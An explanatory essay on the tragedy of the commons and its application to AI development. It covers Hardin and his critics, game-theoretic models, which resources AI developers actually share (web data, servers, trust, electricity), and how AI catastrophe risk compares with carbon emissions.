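# The tragedy of the commons and AI development

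## What is a tragedy of the commons?

A tragedy of the commons occurs when users ruin a shared resource because each gains from taking more while all of them share the damage. The usual example is a pasture open to all herders. A herder who adds a cow keeps the whole value of the cow but bears only a small part of the damage from its grazing, so every herder keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. The tragedy is one kind of collective action problem, a situation in which individuals acting in their own interest produce a result that is worse for all of them than one they could reach together.

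Since the 2010s, researchers, companies and governments have used this model and related ones to explain why developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may take more risk than any of them wants. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, applies the model to AI because, even if every individual AI system were reliable, developers and nations pursuing their own interests could still bring about outcomes that none of them would choose. The model is much older than AI, and the people who developed it were thinking about cattle, fish and human populations.

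### Cattle, fish and people

Aristotle wrote that people take the least care of what the largest number own in common. *The Banality of the Commons* (Banner, 2018) traces this complaint from Aristotle through English farming manuals, including one from 1652 with an estimate that a pasture worth £300 as a common would be worth nearly £1,000 if fenced.

William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, turned the complaint into an argument about incentives in lectures he published in 1833. He imagined two people with a common purse. Each spends a guinea as readily as he would spend half a guinea of his own, because the other bears half the loss. With many partners, the motive to economise disappears. Lloyd used the same reasoning to explain why cattle on a common pasture were "so puny and stunted", but his main subject was population. Thomas Malthus had blamed overpopulation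 on passion getting the better of reason. Lloyd replied that even parents who foresaw everything would have too many children, since each family bore only part of the burden, and that the fault might therefore lie "with the constitution of the society" and not with its members. According to Banner, Lloyd's new point was that people need not be foolish or wicked to produce this result, and that point has remained central to the model.

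Economists came to the subject through fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries to the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here means what a resource earns beyond the cost of working it. In an invented example, a boat costs 20 a day to run and lands fish worth 100, minus 10 for every boat on the water, including itself. Four boats land 60 each and clear 40 each, for a total surplus of 160, the maximum for this fishery. A fifth owner can still clear 30, so he joins, although his boat reduces the other four's earnings by 10 each and the total surplus falls to 150. Others join for the same reason until there are eight boats, each landing 20, spending 20 and making nothing. A single owner of the fishing ground would have stopped at four boats to keep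 the largest surplus.

The fish in this example need not run out. In the economists' account, users can compete away the whole value of a resource while the resource itself survives. This is one reason Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, prefers that account to the more famous one that followed. On the economists' account, the value is lost because nobody has an exclusive right to the fish. A fish belongs to whoever lands it first, so fishers spend money on being first, and one who holds back only leaves more for the rest. Karpoff quotes two American fisheries biologists who saw this in Alaska in 1919. They wrote that whatever a salmon canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

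The biologist Garrett Hardin named the idea in a 1968 article in *Science*. He imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman's gain is nearly +1, since he keeps the proceeds, and his loss is only a small fraction of −1, since all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He used the example to argue for government limits on births, which most later users of the phrase have forgotten. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, point out that Hardin also passed over the economists who had already worked on the problem, including Gordon. Banner thinks the name may have been Hardin's most important contribution.

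Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he argued that a single selfish user gains at the expense of restrained users, who notice that they are losing and begin to give up their restraint. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which he illustrated with laws against bank robbery. A person might like to rob banks but does not want others to, so most people together pass laws that forbid it for everyone, themselves included. On a pasture, a government could cap the size of herds, or divide the land and enforce the boundaries.

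### One example in numbers

In *Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, 100 people each choose between driving and walking. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 of damage to the environment, shared equally, so each person loses 1. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Each person is 8 better off driving, since 10 − 1 = 9 and walking gives only 1. This is true however many others drive, because their damage affects walkers and drivers equally, so all 100 people drive. Together they gain 100 × 10 = 1,000 and suffer 100 × 100 = 10,000, which leaves −9,000, or −90 each, whereas each would have had 1 if they had all walked.

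The same reasoning works with letters. Let *N* people each choose between an act worth *b* to the actor, which costs every one of them *c*, and a harmless alternative worth *a*. Each person acts if *b* − *c* is more than *a*. All of them end up worse off for acting if *b* − *Nc* is less than *a*. Both hold together when

*c* < *b* − *a* < *Nc*.

In the driving example, this is 1 < 9 < 100. If the act does the same harm to each person regardless of the group's size, a larger group widens the range in which the act makes sense for the individual but not for the group.

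Of the 100 in harm that a driver causes the group, 99 falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than the person acting. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the first systematic account of the idea in 1920, and the standard remedy is to charge people for the harm they cause others. *Social Impact* proposes a tax of 99 on driving, exactly the harm to others. A driver would then be left with 10 − 1 − 99 = −90, compared with 1 for walking, so nobody would drive or pay the tax. Poole and Mackworth see two obstacles. People still want to drive, so someone has to persuade them to accept the tax. Someone also has to estimate the damage, which may occur far in the future or in other places.

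### Four kinds of good

Whether a resource can be ruined in this way depends on two properties. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if it is practical to keep people from using it. Both properties are matters of degree, but together they divide goods into four kinds.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a groundwater basin | Public good: a lighthouse beam, national defence |
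| **Easy to exclude people** | Private good: food, clothing | Club good, also called a toll good: a theatre, a private club |

Hardin's pasture, like a fishery, is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves less for others. The danger is that people use too much of it. A public good, such as a lighthouse beam, is also hard to keep from anyone, but one person's use does not diminish it. The danger is therefore that nobody builds the lighthouse, because each shipowner may hope to steer by a light that others have paid for. Enjoying a shared benefit without bearing a share of its cost is called free riding.

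The two problems are easy to confuse because an individual's gains and losses can be the same in both. Suppose that a contribution of 9 to a lighthouse fund brings a benefit of 1 to each of 100 shipowners. A shipowner who contributes pays 9 and gets only 1 back, so nobody contributes, even though each contribution would produce 100 in benefits. The figures are the same in the driving example, where a person who gives up driving sacrifices 9 and spares each of 100 people a harm of 1.

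Yet the remedies differ. A fishery needs fewer boats, which calls for quotas, taxes, or an owner who can exclude people. A lighthouse needs money, from taxes, subsidies, or an agreement among its users. Once it is running, turning ships away would save nothing and could cause wrecks. Frischmann and colleagues complain that "tragedy of the commons" has become a catchphrase for free riding in general, which hides this difference. They give the example of ideas, which are not depleted by use, and much of the growth of knowledge comes from people using each other's ideas. The problem arises earlier, when a would-be inventor doubts that the effort will be rewarded. A policy that treats all free riding as depletion can therefore do harm, so the right remedy depends on the kind of good.

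### The games behind the problem

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these situations more exactly. Its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If a hundred people all drive and each ends up with a result of −90, they are in an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to walking would get −98.

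The two-person version of a tragedy of the commons is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting (making the uncooperative choice, here driving) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With only two people, each car has to do more harm for both to end up worse off when both drive, so we now assume that each car reduces each person's payoff by 6, while driving is still worth 10 and walking 1. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

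| | B walks | B drives |
|---|---|---|
| **A walks** | 1, 1 | −5, 4 |
| **A drives** | 4, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B walks, A gets 4 by driving and 1 by walking. If B drives, A gets −2 by driving and −5 by walking. Driving is better for A by 3 either way, and the same is true for B. So both drive and get −2, when they could have had 1 each by walking. A promise to walk does not help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it even if sure that the other would keep it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a tax, a penalty, or the prospect of meeting again. *Social Impact* treats the tragedy of the commons as this game with many players.

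Many situations that look like a prisoner's dilemma are milder problems, such as the stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Some authors call it an assurance game or a coordination game.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
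| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria in which each hunter settles on one animal. Either both hunt the stag or both hunt hares. A hunter who is sure the other will hunt the stag has no reason to switch, since a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, but doubt about the other hunter can prevent cooperation. If A thinks B will hunt the stag with probability *p*, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* to A on average, so A does it only if *p* is above three quarters. A believable assurance from B may therefore be enough to secure cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance would leave each player just as tempted to defect, so mistaking one game for the other leads to the wrong remedy.

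Collective action problems with more than two parties often have a tipping point. A threshold dilemma is a collective action problem in which disaster is averted only if enough parties contribute. Suppose five households live behind a river bank, each would lose 10 in a flood, and the bank will hold if at least three of them put in work worth 2. A household that expects exactly two others to work should join them, and lose 2 instead of 10. If it expects three others to work, it can stay at home and free ride. If it expects only one, its labour would be wasted. The village can therefore settle with three households working, or with none working and nothing to prevent the flood. If the bank needed all five, free riding would be impossible and the game would become a stag hunt with five hunters.

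### Two errors in Hardin's account

The rules are given in all these games, as they were in Hardin's pasture example. Frischmann and colleagues find two conceptual mistakes in that example, and both affect what anyone can infer from it.

Hardin confused a resource with its governance. The pasture is a resource, and "open to all" is one possible rule about who may use it. As his critics use the word, a commons is an arrangement by which the members of a community share a resource on terms the community sets. Calling the pasture itself "the commons" makes its ruin seem to result from the nature of the resource instead of the rule of open access.

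Hardin also confused open access with a commons. Under open access, nobody owns the resource or can keep others out, whereas a commons is held by a defined group that can exclude outsiders and limit what its members take. Many English commons were held this way, and a custom called stinting limited each herdsman to grazing a fixed number of animals. Hardin therefore described a special case, in which he assumed that the herdsmen never talk to each other or agree on anything.

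Hardin came to accept much of this. He conceded that, judging by his critics, the most serious mistake in his article was leaving out the word "unmanaged", and that a managed commons might work or fail depending on the details. His arithmetic still leads to ruin where newcomers cannot be kept out and users have no way to hold one another to rules. It takes fieldwork to find out how often real communities meet those conditions, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career on it. She and her colleagues found many shared resources that users had sustained for generations under their own rules, and others that had failed.

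## What resource do AI developers share?

Hardin's herdsmen share grass and Gordon's fishermen share fish. Writers who apply the model to AI have proposed many shared resources, from computer chips to society's patience, and the model fits some of them far better than others. Naming AI itself as the shared resource does not help, because AI can be a private, club or public good depending on its context, as Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI*. Each candidate therefore needs its own test for rivalry and excludability.

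### Society's capacity to absorb AI

In the Vox article *AI is a “tragedy of the commons.” We’ve got solutions for that*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2023) proposed that developers share society's capacity to absorb the effects of AI "without tipping into disaster". She compared it to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. A company sees no point in emitting less if another will emit more instead. Similarly, an AI company can reason that if it holds back a product, OpenAI, Google or Baidu will release one. Samuel preferred this comparison to an arms race because a race has a finish line, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and because a laboratory that takes the time to solve a safety problem may help its rivals too.

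Samuel's resource looks like a fishery on both tests. This capacity could be rival because teachers, banks and regulators have limited attention, and each new product takes some of it. Suppose schools can redesign their exams once a year to cope with new AI tools. If one company releases a tool that forces a redesign in January, schools have no time left to deal with another company's tool in March. Exclusion is also hard, because without a law nobody can stop a company from releasing its product.

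Nobody can measure society's capacity to adjust to AI. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but lost jobs, faked voices and cyberattacks have no common unit. These harms probably do not draw on a single capacity either, since an employment office overwhelmed with retraining requests does not make a bank worse at detecting fraud. The capacity can also grow with use. A bank that has learned to detect one kind of faked voice is better prepared for the next, and some AI products help people defend themselves against others. Samuel's idea is useful for drawing attention to speed, because a society that could adjust to a change over ten years may not manage it in one. But regulators could not use it to set a quota, so for now it is a metaphor. Whether AI risk builds up as greenhouse gases do is a separate question.

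### A pasture or a lighthouse?

Another candidate is safety from catastrophe. On LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss the dangers of AI, the post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* applied the model to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. The post argued that everyone gains when such a risk falls, but people value their own safety above a stranger's, so no individual has enough reason to protect everybody. The discussion includes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described reductions in existential risk as "global public goods", which the market may therefore undersupply.

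A commenter objected to the post's title because it refers to a different problem from Bostrom's term. In an ordinary commons, the commenter wrote, people solve the problem by "exclusion": they appoint an owner or curator who limits use or charges for it. Reducing existential risk is more like deciding whether to build a lighthouse, which benefits many people without their knowing it. The hard part is deciding how much to spend, because no market price shows what the protection is worth to people, and voluntary gifts show only the least they would pay.

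The disagreement matters because the two problems have different remedies. If safety is like a pasture, someone has to ration what developers do, for example with licences, a tax on risk or a cap on model size. If it is like a lighthouse, someone has to pay for it. If a company discovers how to stop its models from deceiving users and tells its rivals, its own models remain just as safe and theirs become safer, so restricting access to the discovery would be a mistake. But the company may lose a commercial advantage by sharing, which is a reason for a government to pay for the research. A company that pauses its work has a similar problem. *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, an article from Clemson News, raises the worry that rivals would eventually enjoy the benefits of safer and more transparent AI without having paused themselves.

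Yet funding does not stop a company from running a dangerous experiment, and another commenter on LessWrong had a good reply to the lighthouse objection: "Xrisk mitigation isn't the resource; risky behavior is the resource." The more risk one party takes, the less the others can take before the total becomes unacceptable. Suppose a society will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year from all its AI developers together. Ten developers could each take 0.1%. If one takes 0.55%, the other nine have 0.45% left to share, or 0.05% each.

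This makes risk rival, but only because of the limit. Without an enforced limit, a developer that takes 0.55% does not reduce how much risk the others can take, and the danger it creates is an externality. Fish are rival even without a quota, because a fish in one boat's net cannot end up in another's. The lighthouse is therefore a good analogy for safety research, and the pasture for risk-taking once developers have an agreed limit to use up. Agreeing on a limit is harder than it would be among herdsmen, who can all see the bare ground. As a further commenter noted, people disagree about which existential risks are real, and they will not vote to penalise conduct that they think is harmless.

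Some kinds of protection are not public goods. One example from the same discussion is survival shelters, which a government might build with everyone's taxes but which would hold only a chosen few. Who benefits from AI safety is therefore a separate question.

### The open web

The closest thing AI developers have to a literal shared resource is the text, pictures and code that people have put online, which developers use to train their models. According to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), AI companies reuse the same basic training sets, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, even as they spend more and more on their own data. The paper cites this as evidence of how much the companies owe to the commons. It is also evidence against a simple story of depletion, since a page remains available no matter how many companies train on it.

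Many writers have nonetheless seen a tragedy here. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, warned that AI models might degrade the public data they depend on while returning nothing to those who produced it. In a Stanford working paper of February 2025, summarised in You On AI Field Guide's *The Tragedy of the AI Data Commons*, Max Fang argued that millions of people had contributed this material under rules meant for human readers, and that AI companies then changed the terms without consulting them. His complaint is serious, but it concerns consent and fairness rather than depletion, because copying the material leaves as much of it as before.

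The standard reply to Fang is that copying data does not use it up. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) accepts this but adds that hosting, documenting and checking a dataset does use up labour and equipment. The stored text is non-rival, but it depends on servers to deliver it and people to write more of it, and both could run short.

The servers are plainly rival. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download pictures and videos from Wikipedia and its sister projects had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from automated programs, called crawlers, that were collecting images for AI models. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that traffic doubled.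 For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The network could normally handle such a surge, but crawlers were already using much of its spare capacity.

Crawlers also cost Wikimedia more per page than people do. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps ready in data centres near them. Crawlers fetch everything, including obscure pages that have to come from the main data centre. Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view caused roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

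Smaller projects have less spare server capacity. In a forum thread called *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe*, a user of a robotics wiki reported that a page that used to load in 2 to 10 seconds had taken 83. According to a reply, crawlers were requesting the pages that took the most computing to serve, one after another, and kept changing their internet addresses to the point that the site's limits on how much each visitor could fetch didn't work. Such a server is a common-pool resource much like Hardin's pasture, because overuse slows it down for everyone and its operators cannot tell whom to block.

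Even so, some of the crowding comes from poor management. Wikipedia's text has long been available as a bulk download, which puts far less strain on the servers than crawling. An editor replying to Mueller and colleagues pointed out that the 144 million media files had not been available in bulk for over a decade, so even a considerate developer had no good way to collect them. Mueller answered that crawlers also scraped material available in bulk, probably because companies prefer a tool that works on any website.

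### Will people keep writing?

The supply of new writing is a harder case. Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, define the tragedy as many organisations drawing on content to train their models while the incentive to create and check good content decays because nobody pays for it. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) likewise predicts a "downward spiral" in the quality and diversity of online content. This problem is closer to that of the lighthouse than the pasture, because developers don't use up the writing, but too few people may be willing to produce more.

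Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, is a striking example. It received 207,204 new questions in March 2014 and only 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI does not explain the whole decline. The site had a reputation for hostile moderation, and the yearly number of questions had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, from about 2.18 million to 1.34 million. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Over the next three years, the number fell by another 92%, to 108,981. The archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers remains, but little new material is being added.

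It is less clear that the developers suffer for this, as Hardin's herdsmen do when they ruin their own pasture. Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, observe that models have kept improving while the communities that supplied their training data shrank. One reason may be that programmers who once posted a problem publicly now work through it with an AI tool, and the record goes to the company that runs the tool. Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure". The public still benefits, because companies sell access to their models cheaply or give it away, but a company could raise the price or withdraw the service at any time.

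If they are right, most of the loss falls on volunteers and people who relied on open archives, and the developers are more like a factory upstream of a fishery than the fishers who depend on it. Vincent and Pham also acknowledge that it may be too soon to see the full harm. Developers could still run short of fresh, reliable material, especially on subjects where their own users' conversations are a poor substitute.

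### The fences go up

*Training Data Governance* (Fagan, 2026) describes how AI summaries keep readers away from the sites they draw on, and how publishers have responded with paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to state which pages they are willing to let crawlers fetch. In April 2023, according to *terms.txt* (2026), almost none of the text in several large training collections came from sites whose robots.txt restricted AI crawlers. A year later, the share was more than 5% overall and more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) called this a "rapid decline of the AI data commons".

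Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Surfacing shared incentives* reports that by December 2025 about 5.6 million websites had blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, nearly 70% more than six months earlier. But a robots.txt file is only a request. It cannot set a price or check whether a visitor identified as GPTBot really is GPTBot. Site owners also feared that refusing AI training would make their sites disappear from search results. In September 2026 the internet services company Cloudflare announced controls, developed on a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that let a site stay in search while refusing training (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026).

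Restrictions on access are turning web text from a public good into a club good. They protect servers and give owners something to sell. Unlike a fence around a pasture, however, they don't leave more for anyone else, because copying text doesn't use it up.

Exclusion is also uneven across sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites and found that 60% of the reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The study does not establish how this affects models. If crawlers respect these requests, the text still available to them will be worse on average than the web as a whole.

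### Public trust

Developers can also share a reputation, as the blocking of crawlers shows. When one crawler behaves badly, sites become less willing to admit careful ones. Invest in Open Infrastructure notes that many sites now use blunt methods that cannot tell AI crawlers from other bots, so they also block archivists and researchers.

Public trust in AI could work in the same way. Suppose one of five companies can save 30 by skipping a safety test, but the scandal that follows costs each of the five 20 in lost customers. The company that skipped the test gains 10, but the five together lose 70. If each company faces the same choice, they will ruin the public trust that all of them wanted to keep.

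This holds only if customers blame the whole industry. If they can tell which company was careless, that company bears the full 100 and has a strong incentive to run the test. Trust is therefore a common-pool resource to the extent that the public cannot tell developers apart, and independent testing could make part of that trust specific to each company. Trust is also a narrower concern than safety, because a company can protect its reputation by hiding a danger as well as by removing it.

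### Chips, electricity and water

Computing power is rival, because a chip that one company is using is not available to another. But sellers can easily refuse to supply chips, and Garrido-Merchán notes that chips are also easy to detect and count, and that very few manufacturers make them. Chips are therefore private goods. When developers compete for them, the price rises and rations the supply, as it does for any scarce good in a market, so there is no tragedy of the commons.

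Garrido-Merchán calls electricity "unambiguously rival" and wants to treat it as part of an AI commons instead of as an external cost. But a commons must also be hard to exclude people from, and a power company meters its customers and can disconnect them, which makes electricity a private good. The problem is the costs that the bill leaves out, such as carbon emissions and new equipment that other customers help to pay for.

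Suppose a town's grid can deliver 100 megawatts, and households use 70 at the busiest hour. A new data centre needs 50, so the power company spends 120 million on an expansion. If it spreads the cost over all customers in proportion to their use, households pay 70 million for capacity they did not need. If it charges the data centre the full 120 million, this particular externality disappears, and the developer has to decide whether the site is still worth having.

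Whether water is a common-pool resource depends on how a data centre gets it. A city that supplies a data centre through a meter can charge for the water or cut it off. A data centre with its own well may draw on the same groundwater as the farms around it, and unless someone limits pumping, each user lowers the water level for the rest. That groundwater is a textbook common-pool resource, but the other users are mostly farms and households. Sharing it can explain a dispute between a data centre and its neighbours, but not why rival developers take more risk than any of them wants.

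### Five layers

Garrido-Merchán groups the literal resources into five layers: energy, computing power, data, models, and knowledge and evaluation. The last includes shared software and benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The layers depend on one another, since energy runs the computing equipment and developers use computing power and data to make models. Opening one layer may therefore achieve little. A developer whose model anyone can download still keeps most of the power if nobody else has the chips to run it or can see what data went into it.

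A model is a public good once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can copy them without leaving less for others. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, the model is a club good, since the developer can exclude people who don't pay.

To count as a commons in this scheme, a resource need only be "subtractable" in some respect, meaning that overuse or neglect can degrade it. This test is weak, since a lighthouse would pass because it needs maintenance, though it is the standard example of a public good. The test does identify real maintenance problems. Benchmarks, for instance, lose their value when their questions leak into training data, because a model can then score well by having seen the answers. One developer's carelessness can therefore make a benchmark less useful for every developer.

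The five layers are the easiest resources to identify, but they do not include safety, trust or the capacity to absorb change, which are what most people have in mind when they call AI development a tragedy of the commons.

| Candidate | Does one user leave less for others? | Can anyone keep users out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's capacity to absorb AI | Probably, but nobody can measure it | Not without new laws | Metaphor |
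| Safety from catastrophe, and published safety research | No | Rarely | Public good |
| Risk-taking | Only under an agreed limit | Only with enforcement | Externality; a common-pool resource once there is a limit |
| Public trust in AI | Yes, when one company's failure harms all | Only if the public can tell companies apart | Common-pool resource |
| Existing web text and datasets | No | Increasingly | Public good, becoming a club good |
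| Servers of open websites | Yes | With difficulty | Common-pool resource |
| New public writing | No, but someone has to produce it | Increasingly | Public good, becoming a club good |
| Models | No, apart from the computing power they need | Yes, unless the developer publishes the weights | Club good, or public good if published |
| Benchmarks | Yes, if the questions leak | With difficulty, once public | Public good that careless use can spoil |
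| Chips | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Private good with externalities |
| Groundwater | Yes | With difficulty | Common-pool resource |

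## How closely does AI risk resemble pollution of the atmosphere?

Samuel's comparison between AI and the atmosphere draws on a familiar account of climate change. In *When Maximizing Individual Interests Can Make Us All Lose*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls the atmosphere "a perfect example" of a tragedy of the commons. Emitting greenhouse gases costs little or nothing, and burning fuel is profitable for companies and convenient for their customers, but everyone shares the damage. Bengio sees the same pattern in overfishing and in the use of antibiotics, where each patient or farmer benefits from a dose but resistant bacteria spread to everybody. His essay does not apply the argument to the dangers of AI.

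In his Clemson News article on free riding, the philosopher Tim Juvshik called climate change "a particularly close parallel" to AI risk because neither greenhouse gases nor the dangers of AI stay in the country that produces them. The United Nations cannot enforce the Paris Agreement on climate change, so if the European Union and China cut their emissions, the United States and India could benefit while continuing to emit. Similarly, if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could continue theirs.

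This part of the analogy is sound, but it applies to any externality that crosses borders. Whether the remedies for climate change would also work for AI depends on how the harm builds up, whether anyone can measure it, and whether people can recover from a mistake.

### The carbon budget

The atmosphere's capacity for carbon dioxide depends on how much warming people will accept, because there is no fixed point at which it is full. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and warming rises roughly in line with the total that people have emitted, so any limit on warming implies a limit on future emissions, which scientists call the remaining carbon budget.

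The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the budget for keeping warming to 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. It projected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, a rate that would use up the budget in about three and a half years (150 ÷ 43.3). A year earlier, CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) gave 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, but 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C.

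Once countries have agreed on a limit to global warming, each tonne of carbon dioxide that one of them emits leaves a tonne less for the others. An agreed limit on catastrophic risk from AI would be harder to share out, because nobody knows how much a particular training run adds to the chance of catastrophe, whereas climate scientists can calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes.

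Timing also matters more for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same harm whether a factory emits it this year or next. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models companies whose AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, while their safety research makes every later stage less dangerous. With his illustrative figures, a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay can therefore make the same technology safer, but in the model it also exposes people for longer to systems that are already dangerous. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only add to the risk.

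### Four ways contributions combine

Climate change is one of several kinds of problem in which the outcome for a group depends on what each member does. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually assumed contributions to a public good add up. But for some goods only the smallest contribution matters, and for others only the largest. The economist Scott Barrett's later classification includes goods that countries provide by refraining from something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied this classification to AI development.

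| Kind of good | What the result depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total of all contributions | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease |
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining from an act | Not using nuclear weapons |

Free riding is a serious problem when the result depends on everyone's total effort, since each country's emissions cut is a small part of the total. It is less serious for a weakest-link good. Suppose a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section, and each household builds one section. A household that builds lower than its neighbours reduces its own protection too, so it has good reason to match them. Hirshleifer found that people come closer to providing enough of such goods, and he used this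 to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

AI Impacts was fairly optimistic about goods that depend on the single best effort, because one country may find it worthwhile to deflect an asteroid on its own. Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision tends to fall further short for these goods. Both can be right, depending on the cost. Suppose asteroid defence is worth 30 to each of ten countries. If it costs 20, any one of them will pay for it. If it costs 50, none will pay alone, although the defence is worth 300 to them together.

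The AI Impacts essay assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It treated the technical problem of making such a system safe as one of single best effort, because one good solution could serve everyone. It treated the temptation for a government to seize the benefits for its own country as a problem of mutual restraint. Fear that another government would do this could start a race in which governments neglected safety. The essay expressed hope for something like the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even when they would have brought a military advantage.

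Companies have led the development of AI instead, but the distinction is still useful. It should also separate discovering a safety method from using it. One laboratory can discover a method for everyone, but each developer has to use it. Discovery depends on the best effort, but if any developer could cause a catastrophe alone, protection depends largely on the weakest link.

### The arithmetic of independent risks

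An article in Time compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person who sprints may break the ice under all of them. Emissions, by contrast, add up across countries. If ten countries emit 2 billion tonnes each, a country that stops lowers the total by 2 billion whatever the others do.

For catastrophes, let *p*₁ be the first developer's chance of causing one, *p*₂ the second's, and so on up to *p*ₙ. If the risks are independent, the world escapes only if every developer avoids disaster, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

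*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6%. This is much like climate change, because the developer that stops gives up its whole business while most of the danger remains.

Suppose one developer takes a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe and the other nine take a 1% risk each. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99⁹ = 26.9%. If the reckless developer stops, it falls to 8.6%. If one of the careful developers stops instead, it falls only to 26.2%. Under the same formula, the risk therefore resembles an aggregate-effort problem when developers are alike and a weakest-link problem when one is far more dangerous than the rest.

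Gan makes these risks add up as tonnes do by converting them to hazards. The hazards sum to a total *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is *P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. A 1% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.010 and a 20% risk to a hazard of 0.223, so the reckless developer uses as much of a "hazard budget" as 22 careful ones. If anyone could measure hazards, a regulator could ration them much like carbon.

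Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, whereas an AI developer that takes a 2% risk of catastrophe will most likely see none, and may wrongly conclude that its methods were safe.

The calculation also assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If ten developers copy the same flawed method, their systems may all fail in the same way. In the extreme case, the ten 2% risks are a single 2% risk, and one developer stopping would not reduce it, because the other nine would still be using the flawed method.

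Rivals may also react when one company slows down. In Gan's main scenario, three companies racing at full speed have a combined 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one nearly stopped its research on making AI more capable and the others carried on as before, his formula would put the risk at about 61%. In the model, the others also slow down somewhat, which lowers the risk to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same slow pace would lower it to 6%. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the results are not a forecast.

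The formula also applies to different kinds of danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developing it carries several independent risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Three such risks at 5% each would give a 14.3% chance of at least one catastrophe. Eliminating one of them, for instance by ensuring that AI systems did what their operators intended, would still leave a 9.8% chance.

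### Slow harm and sudden harm

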